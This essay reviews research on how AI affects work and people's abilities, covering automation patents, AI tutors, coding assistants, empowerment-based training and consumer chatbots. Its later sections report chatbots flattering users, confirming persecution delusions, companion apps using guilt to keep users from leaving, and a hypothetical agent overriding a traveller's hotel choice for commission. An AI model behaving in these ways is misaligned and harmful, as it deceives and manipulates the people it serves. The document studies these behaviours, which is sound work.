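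The two economists compared how much the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55 changed in each country from 1993 to 2014. Where this ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points, companies installed 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, in a period when the average increase was 3. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot use between them would have been about half as large.

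Robots might also affect the age of a workforce, for instance if a country that needs fewer factory workers attracts fewer young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from past birth rates, which later robots can't have changed, and got similar results. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less convincing than one between crops in a single country. But ageing countries also bought and patented more of other kinds of automatic machinery, and they didn't buy more manual machine tools or computers. A general enthusiasm for technology would probably have increased those purchases too.

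Automation driven by an ageing workforce may do workers little harm, since a robot that replaces a retiring worker needn't displace anybody. Harm is more likely when employers automate a job because it pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere, since that worker is still available for work.

This seems to have been common in the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation moved people out of jobs with high rents. They attribute 52 per cent of the increase in wage inequality between groups of workers since 1980 to automation, about a fifth of that through lost rents. They infer that automation targeted rents by looking at which workers lost most, rather than by studying a sudden event like the end of the bracero programme. This is better evidence of which machines employers chose to use than of why anyone invented them. The minimum-wage results come closer to testing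 whether rents affect invention, because a minimum wage raises pay without making workers scarcer or more skilled.

### Inventions that create work

Wages and ageing help explain when companies invent machines that replace people. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares how these inventions and inventions that augment work affected US jobs between 1940 and 2018.

To find new kinds of work, they used the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. The Bureau updates the index every decade, and a title counts as new if it wasn't in the previous edition. "Technician, fingernail" appeared in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The index can lag behind events. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910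 census, but "Airplane designer" wasn't added until 1950.

The economists then used software to compare the text of every US utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation: a list of its job titles, which shows what the occupation produces, and an official dictionary's description of the tasks its workers perform. The software represents the meanings of words as numbers and measures how close a patent is to each description. A patent counts as augmentation if it resembles the occupation's products and as automation if it resembles the workers' tasks. A patent can count as both or neither.

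| Patent | Occupation it matches | Description it resembles | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails | Personal appearance workers | What they produce | Augmentation |
| Highly efficient solar power conversion | Electrical and electronics engineers | What they produce | Augmentation |
| Automatic mail processing apparatus | Mail and paper handlers | Tasks they perform | Automation |
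| Wash-and-wear coat | Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | Tasks they perform | Automation |

Both terms are broader here than in ordinary use. A wash-and-wear coat counts as automation because it reduces the amount of work for laundries, though it doesn't do the washing itself. An invention can count as augmentation if it improves or extends what an occupation offers, even if it doesn't help workers with their current tasks.

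Autor and colleagues found that employment and total wages grew in occupations with more augmenting inventions and shrank in those with more automating ones. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation didn't predict where they would appear. The contrast is more convincing because occupations with many inventions of one kind tend to have many of the other, so it isn't simply a difference between technical and non-technical jobs.

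A growing occupation may attract inventors, which would make augmentation look more useful than it is. To deal with this, the economists used breakthrough patents from about 20 years earlier to predict the later flow of inventions. They still found that augmentation led to new kinds of work and more jobs in an occupation, while automation reduced its employment without creating new kinds of work there.

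New work also depends on demand. Fewer new job titles appeared in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, and more appeared where population changes increased demand. This helps to explain the growth of new jobs in personal services, which had few augmenting inventions. Many jobs in personal services pay badly, so a new title does not guarantee a good job. Because the study compares occupations with each other, it does not rule out that an invention removing jobs in one occupation creates them in others.

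Since 1980 the damage from automation seems to have grown while the benefit from augmentation has not, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to confirm this. If the trend is real, redirecting invention towards augmentation could help workers a lot. Making labour cheaper probably wouldn't be enough, because Hémous and colleagues found that wages affected automation patents but not other machinery patents. A government that wants more augmenting inventions may have to reward them directly.

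### Fuel prices and car engines

Evidence from the car industry suggests that policy can encourage one type of invention and discourage another. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. When companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology.

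Companies also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had patented before, and to follow what other inventors around them were doing. This supports the claim by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson that AI developers who start with automation will find it easier to continue. It is also an argument for acting early, before developers have so much experience with automation that only a large incentive would change their direction.

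A government would find it harder to do the same for AI. Patent offices already have codes that identify fossil-fuel engines, and a tax on fuel makes those engines less attractive without anyone having to classify them. No such codes existed for automation in machinery, so Hémous and colleagues searched patents for words such as "robot" and worked out which technical categories used them most. AI software is even harder to classify, because a single feature, such as Empowerment Companion's check on finished work, can serve either the cleaner or the manager. A tax or subsidy based on this classification would give developers a reason to describe every product as augmentation.

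Fuel taxes also raise a cost that drivers already pay. A driver who buys a more efficient car saves money at once, so carmakers have a reason to make such cars. An employer who buys software that preserves a worker's skills or independence may get little of the benefit, so policy would have to create a reward that the market doesn't offer.

### From machines to AI

Unlike a tomato harvester, which has one use, the same AI model can be sold to an insurer that wants to replace its clerks and to another that wants to give its clerks advice. Wages in one occupation may therefore influence the products companies build with a model more than they influence the model itself. An employer can also turn a helpful tool into a surveillance tool by changing its settings, and patent counts would not detect that change. This history is so much more informative about replacement than about domination.

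The effect of wages also depends on how close the machine's cost is to the worker's. If a clerk handles a claim for $20 and a machine does it equally well for $19, a 10 per cent pay cut makes the clerk cheaper. If AI does it for $2, the AI is still far cheaper after the same cut. Farm and factory machines often cost close enough to what workers did that small changes in wages mattered, as seems to have been the case with the tomato harvester in California. Where AI is far cheaper than people and does the work as well, changes in pay may have less effect on what developers build.

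AI may also reverse the finding that higher pay for skilled workers discouraged automation. Factories needed those workers to run the machines, but when AI can write software or review contracts, higher pay for the people who do that work could encourage automation. Hémous and colleagues suggest studying how far rising pay for high-skilled workers explains the emergence of AI.

A policy that raises low pay can encourage companies to invent replacements for the workers it is meant to help. One country acting alone should have only a small effect on invention. If it makes up a tenth of a machine maker's market and raises its minimum wage by 10 per cent, the average minimum wage across that market rises by 1 per cent, which implies about 2 per cent more automation patents. If every country did the same, automation patents would rise by about 20 per cent. Employers in a country that acts alone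 could still respond quickly by buying machines that already exist, as California's tomato growers did.

Pay that rises because workers produce more doesn't create the same incentive. If a diagnostic tool lets an airline mechanic complete 10 per cent more repairs and their pay also rises by 10 per cent, the airline still pays the same wages per repair.

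## Experiments on how the design of AI changes what people can do

Incentives can steer AI towards empowerment only if developers know how to build AI that empowers people. To find out whether they do, researchers give people different versions of an AI, or none at all. They then measure what people can do with the AI and what they can still do after it is taken away. They measure both because someone may produce better work with an AI while becoming less able to do that work alone.

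### Two tutors built on the same model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

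Some classes practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot with instructions to help the pupil solve the problem. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to ask what the pupil had tried, give hints and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answers and notes on common mistakes. The remaining classes had only their textbook and notes. In the table, the scores for the AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

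| Practised with | Practice score | Change from textbook group | Exam score | Change from textbook group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 48% higher | 26.7% | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 127% higher | 31.7% | No clear difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils copied GPT Base's answers, which were right only about half the time. If pupils had been learning wrong methods from it, its faulty reasoning on a practice problem should have lowered their scores on the matching exam problem, but it didn't. Its arithmetic errors also lowered their practice marks about as much as its logical errors did, although pupils should have found the arithmetic errors easier to spot. Pupils using GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly described their own attempts.

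A few paragraphs of instructions, plus some work by teachers, removed the harm. Pupils who practised with GPT Tutor still did no better on the exam than those who used a textbook. Both tutors narrowed the gaps between pupils' marks in practice, but not in the exam.

Pupils with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. If users can't tell that they are losing a skill, developers have little financial incentive to protect it.

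Another trial gives better evidence that design can add to learning. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes students who learned to program with an AI tutor that didn't give any of them the answers. Half worked through problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, the AI kept adjusting the difficulty based on how they were doing, and these students did better on the final exam. Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the order of the problems was the only difference between the groups.

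### Asking for answers or explanations

Users can sometimes protect their own learning by using an ordinary assistant differently. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Anthropic, which presents the study as its own, reports that 52 mostly junior engineers took part. Those with AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz soon afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was largest on debugging, a skill they would need to check AI-written code. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

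Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the finding is more credible than one that favored them would be. The average also doesn't show the large differences in how people used the AI.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
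| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked for explanations may be the ones who would have learned more anyway.

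The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that participants had no incentive to teach themselves Trio. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible. This makes the study poor evidence about people who want to learn, though many junior employees work under similar pressure.

People can still do worse on their own after using a more accurate AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4, and supplied it with the solutions in advance. In their second trial, 585 people did 11 fraction problems with or without this assistant, then three more on their own. Those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for those who hadn't.

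Their first trial had found a much larger gap, 57 per cent for people who had used AI against 73 per cent for those who had not. But it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 41 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. Weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying. The second trial avoided this problem by testing everybody before anyone could use the AI, so its smaller gap is more reliable. The second trial also weakens the claim about persistence, because people who had used AI skipped 10 per cent of the final problems and the others skipped 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

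In the second trial, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar starting scores, but here too people chose how to use the AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, so asking for answers was a sensible way to finish the task.

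*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, also found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That comparison is dated, but together with the GPT-5 trial it suggests that a model's ability matters less to learning than what people have it do.

An ordinary AI can even improve learning if it takes over the right part of the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the gain lasted the week. They had spent less time writing and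 more time looking for information. The AI helped with the essay, but the tests measured knowledge of the topic. The Turkish pupils, by contrast, had the AI do the same work that their exam tested.

### Suggestions for customer support staff

People can also learn from an AI at work, even when it offers them complete answers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support staff at a large software company. An assistant based on one of OpenAI's models read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the staff could send, edit or ignore. This assistant resembled Coach, the imaginary product for the furniture shop.

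The company introduced the assistant to different staff at different times, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet have it. The order was not random, which makes the comparison less reliable than a randomised trial. Staff with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more queries an hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled resolved about 30 per cent more. Staff who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as staff who had more than six months' experience but no assistant. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their replies fell a little.

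Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the software failed and the suggestions stopped, staff still worked faster than they had before they first got the assistant. Some of that gain could be ordinary practice, but it was larger for those who had followed the suggestions closely. This is the opposite of the skill loss in Caosun and Aral's model, which assumes that people can't learn from AI. Perhaps the staff learned more than the Turkish pupils because they had to judge each reply before sending it to a real customer, and because the same kinds of query kept coming up.

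The job improved in other ways too. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new staff quit.

The benefits to staff still depend on what the employer does with the extra output. If the number of queries stays the same, 87 people can now do the work of 100. The data don't cover wages, hiring or the total demand for staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies might respond by hiring more novices, or by developing AI that replaces them entirely. They also found that the best staff came to follow the AI more often, even though the AI made their replies slightly worse. If experts wrote fewer original answers, later versions of the AI would have less to learn from, and the economists ask whether companies should pay staff for the data they provide.

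### Phone calls for deaf couriers

A voice tool makes phone calls for Chinese couriers with hearing impairments, who could not make them themselves. The courier chooses or types a message, such as a request for the door code, and the tool phones the customer and speaks it in a natural voice. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) compared these couriers with other couriers before and after the tool was introduced.

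In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), a US research institute, two of the economists date the tool to mid-2022, earlier than Acemoglu and colleagues do, and describe more modest effects. Before the tool was introduced, couriers with hearing impairments earned 10 per cent less an hour than others and received over 30 per cent more bad ratings, each of which brought a fine. The tool closed about two-thirds of the gap in ratings and a third of the gap in hourly pay, leaving these couriers with about 7 per cent lower hourly pay than others.

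Something else at the platform could have changed at the same time. But the couriers gained most at the last stage of a delivery, when they deal with the customer, and those with the most severe hearing loss benefited most. The tool explains both patterns better than a general improvement at the platform would.

The platform built the tool voluntarily. These couriers were already more profitable than others because they worked longer hours and left less often, and the tool made them more profitable still. A rival platform soon introduced its own version. Hoffman cautions that employers may gain too little from helping people with rarer disabilities, in which case governments might have to intervene. The interviewer, Steven Davis, adds that these couriers may stay because they have fewer alternatives. In Lovett's terms, having fewer alternatives would leave them more exposed to domination,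 even with better pay.

### When a person adds to the AI

All of these studies compare people with and without AI, but an employer deciding whether to keep its staff also wants to know how well the AI would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

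Results varied by task around this average. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed at creating content, and at tasks where people were better than the AI. Clark (2024) points out in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that where the AI was better, giving a person the final decision lowered the quality of the results. In one experiment, an AI alone judged correctly whether reviews were fake 73 per cent of the time, and a person and the AI together were less accurate.

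A person can make an AI's decisions worse even when most of the person's own judgements are right. For example, an AI might decide 90 of 100 insurance claims correctly, while a clerk working alone would get 75 right. If the clerk overrules the AI on 15 claims, correcting five mistakes but reversing ten correct decisions, together they get 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right. That is better than the clerk alone but worse than the AI alone. The clerk improves on the AI only by correcting more decisions than they spoil, and an AI that gets 98 claims right leaves only two to correct.

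The experiments in that review used AI that is now several years old, so their average does not predict results with current models. Based on the arithmetic, a human veto will probably lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. People have more to contribute to open-ended work like the tasks Epoch AI tested, where the best models still fell short of a competent employee.

### Training AI to increase a person's control

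Developers mostly train assistants to imitate experts or to produce what people seem to want, and both methods can encourage an assistant to finish the job by itself. Some researchers have instead tried to train AI to increase a person's control over what happens next. They call this empowerment, but define it more narrowly than Kabeer does, as the information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world:

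I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

A is the person's action, S is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). If knowing the person's action removes most of the uncertainty about the later state, the person has a lot of control.

For example, a traveller asks an AI agent to book one of four hotels and is equally likely to choose any of them. One hotel pays the agent's owner a commission.

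| What the agent books | Uncertainty about the hotel | Uncertainty left once the choice is known | Traveller's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the traveller's choice | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The traveller's choice half the time, otherwise the hotel that pays commission | 1.55 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Always the hotel that pays commission | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the middle row, the agent ignores the traveller's instructions half the time, which removes 60 per cent of the traveller's control. One can calculate this loss without knowing which hotel the traveller prefers. But the measure assigns 2 bits both to a choice between four nearly identical hotels and to a choice between four careers, whereas Kabeer cares whether people can make the choices that shape their lives.

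*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer's next word can't carry more information about the finished program than there is uncertainty about that word. Typing predictable code therefore gives the programmer little control, so the assistant can write it for them. The assistant should stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

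To find those points, they took existing programs, cut each one off at a random place and had a language model estimate how likely the text that followed was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch of that text that satisfied this condition:

−log₂ P(suggested text given the program so far) < η

The researchers choose the threshold η. If they set it to 0.32, the whole suggestion must have a probability above 2^−0.32, or about 80 per cent. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 40 per cent. The first three together have a probability of 81 per cent, but all four together have 32 per cent, so the assistant learns to stop after the third word.

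This finds unpredictable words, which are not always important. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

When another AI played the programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with a more conventional form of training. Eighteen people then used the assistant for 15 minutes and a version without this training for another 15, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained version. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them rather than 6.2 per cent. They therefore accepted fewer suggestions from the trained version, roughly 17 compared with 21, so they seem to have preferred it because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more of their code. For this study, the researchers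 set η to 4, which let the assistant continue until the probability fell to about 6 per cent. It therefore made many more of the programmer's choices than it would have under the 80 per cent rule.

Ellis and colleagues used only competitive programming problems, which differ from ordinary software work. The results do not show whether people understood their programs any better. The method could also hinder beginners. A language model can easily predict the next step in routine algebra, so an assistant trained this way would tend to fill it in, although a pupil may need to practise that step. A measure suited to pupils would have to count how they do in a later exam as well as the work they complete with the assistant.

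*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also gives a mathematical reason to expect empowerment to be useful. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent's average reward across many possible goals has a minimum proportional to the square root of its empowerment. The proof is about an AI agent's own empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power, so it matters a great deal whose control the developer chooses to increase.

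The method is easy to try because it needs only existing text, not user ratings. It also avoids rewarding an assistant for flattering users. But a developer would still need a reason to sell an assistant that does less.

### Who would choose the better design

In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a member of staff kept pupils from opening other websites. At home, a pupil who wants the answer can leave GPT Tutor for an ordinary chatbot. Developers offer products designed for learning, and Anthropic mentions a learning mode in its own coding assistant and Study Mode in ChatGPT. But users have to want these modes, and the pupils with the plain chatbot hadn't noticed that it harmed their learning.

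Schools and employers could choose the better design for their students and workers, but they rarely have the information to do it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover many people but don't show what those people are learning to do for themselves. Experiments can measure that, but they are small and usually short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, and Liu and colleagues took the AI away after about ten minutes. The harm might build up over years of use, or it might fade as people learn when to ask for an explanation.

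An employer could find out by having staff work without the AI now and then, as happened by accident to the support staff when the software failed. The employer would lose some output on those days, and a manager who expects to leave soon would see little of the benefit. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilot. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, recommended that pilots use autopilot as little as possible so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

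## Evidence on consumer chatbots: approval, engagement and advertising

People choose consumer chatbots themselves and can stop using them at any time, so developers have to keep them satisfied. That protects customers of most products, but a chatbot can satisfy people while misleading them, and they may never find out. The Turkish pupils who copied answers from GPT Base similarly didn't notice that they were learning less. It therefore matters whether the answers people like best, and keep paying for, also leave them able to judge and decide for themselves.

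### How ratings train a chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then teaches it to give answers that people like. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and users click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The developer uses these judgements to train a preference model, a second AI that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use training examples generated from written principles, but that human ratings are still central.

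Training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose a share p of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that politely disagrees. If the preference model has learned the raters' tastes exactly, the standard method changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing as follows:

new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

β measures how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement and β is 0.1, the odds that the chatbot agrees rise by a factor of (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that agreed half the time before would then agree 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the other answer.

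Training chatbots on users' ratings is one likely source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can rate the answer at once, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice. A developer may collect ratings to find out which answers are good and still end up with a flattering product. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions among chatbot users, treats the link between human feedback and sycophancy as a hypothesis. Another possible source is the text that models learn from, in which people flatter each other.

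### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

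They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or the person might know what they think but send an official comment, drafted by the AI, that fails to express it.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The last column of the table applies the rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

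| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened | Conversations a day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% | 76,000 with severe potential, 48,000 with signs |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI for moral verdicts | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | At least 10,000 with severe potential |
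| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | At least 10,000 with severe potential, 18,000 with signs |

Severe potential of each kind therefore appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in acute crisis. At the same volume, that would be more than 300,000 conversations a day.

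The risk varies a lot by subject. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In the worst cases, the AI answered "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of persecution, or wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent such messages later told the AI "it wasn't me".

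To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read and rate the conversations. The main model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a moderate case rated severe would still count as agreement. The researchers warn against treating the resulting rates as precise.

Potential for disempowerment also doesn't always lead to harm. Doctors strongly influence what patients believe and do about their health, and most patients are better off for it. Signs of actual disempowerment are better evidence of harm, but the researchers think they found too few of them, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. Rates at other companies could be higher or lower, since their models behave differently and attract different users.

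Some people also want to defer to AI. A person who struggles to write to an estranged brother may be glad to send the AI's version, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless it affects whether people can perceive, judge and act for themselves. By that rule, a driver who can no longer navigate without GPS is not disempowered. The study was therefore not designed to detect the loss of ability that experiments on learning and coding measure.

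### Users approved of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each kind of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they hadn't noticed. It was well below average where users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by the users' regret.

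Training a model directly on these ratings would risk rewarding the conversations that Sharma and colleagues worry about. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked the warmth or the practical help rather than the part that could mislead them.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, although the increase took several months. Another possible explanation is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain and personal conversations become a larger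 part of the sample. The trend is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot became more disempowering.

The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favours disempowering replies. They had an AI write thousands of conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each conversation, drew samples of increasing size from them, and picked the reply in each sample that the preference model scored highest. As the samples grow, the share of disempowering replies among those picked should rise if the preference model favours them and fall if it penalises them.

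The share hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model didn't reproduce the approval found in users' ratings, but it did little to correct the problem. The test could have missed a small effect, because the AI that graded the replies sometimes classified near-identical ones differently.

### Advice that takes the user's side

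Unlike records of conversations, experiments can show whether sycophancy changes what people think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

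In three experiments with 2,405 people, some received a reply that took their side in a dispute and others a reply that said they were wrong.

| Experiment | People | How far they felt in the right, compared with those told they were wrong | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute; the AI's tone was warm or neutral | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute; the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
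| Eight-turn chat about a real dispute from the person's own life | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These effects did not clearly change when the reply had a warmer tone, or when it was labeled as coming from a person rather than an AI. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the study under the same title. In its live chats, people whose AI took their side rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. People described the AI as "objective" about equally often whether or not it took their side.

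The comparison in the live chats exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. The researchers told one AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering AI endorsed people about as often as commercial products do, but the other was much harsher than a fair adviser would be. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

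People were only 13 per cent keener to return to an AI that flattered them than to one that condemned them. The gap might be even smaller for a chatbot that disagreed fairly. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because flattery keeps people coming back, but reducing it may hurt engagement less than they fear.

Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions, but people with strong delusions may both write more and receive more endorsement. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a survey of learners, found that those who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic depended on it more and reported less autonomy, though dependence might be the cause rather than the result.

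### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, so users often say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

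| App | Showed ads | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a social purpose. Its result fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But the researchers included it because they expected it to behave better, and data from one app can't separate the effects of its revenue and its purpose. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences among the other five apps, because Chai showed ads and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika and Character.AI had no ads and still tried to keep people talking.

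The apps' owners may not have planned this behaviour. A model that plays a devoted partner can learn clingy goodbyes from fiction, and some of these apps run characters that users have written. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, distinguishes risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from a product's incentives, which it treats as hypotheses. The manipulative replies are an observed risk, but the motive behind them is still an inference.

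De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed 42 seconds.

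Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Time spent on an app is therefore a poor measure of its value to the user.

Engagement is also an unreliable guide to profit. In a final experiment, the same tactics for keeping users from leaving made people more inclined to quit the app, criticise it and consider the company legally liable. Needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A company that monitored its own data might therefore stop its companions from begging users to stay but keep the teasing hints, which hold people longest and annoy them less.

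### Selling inside an answer

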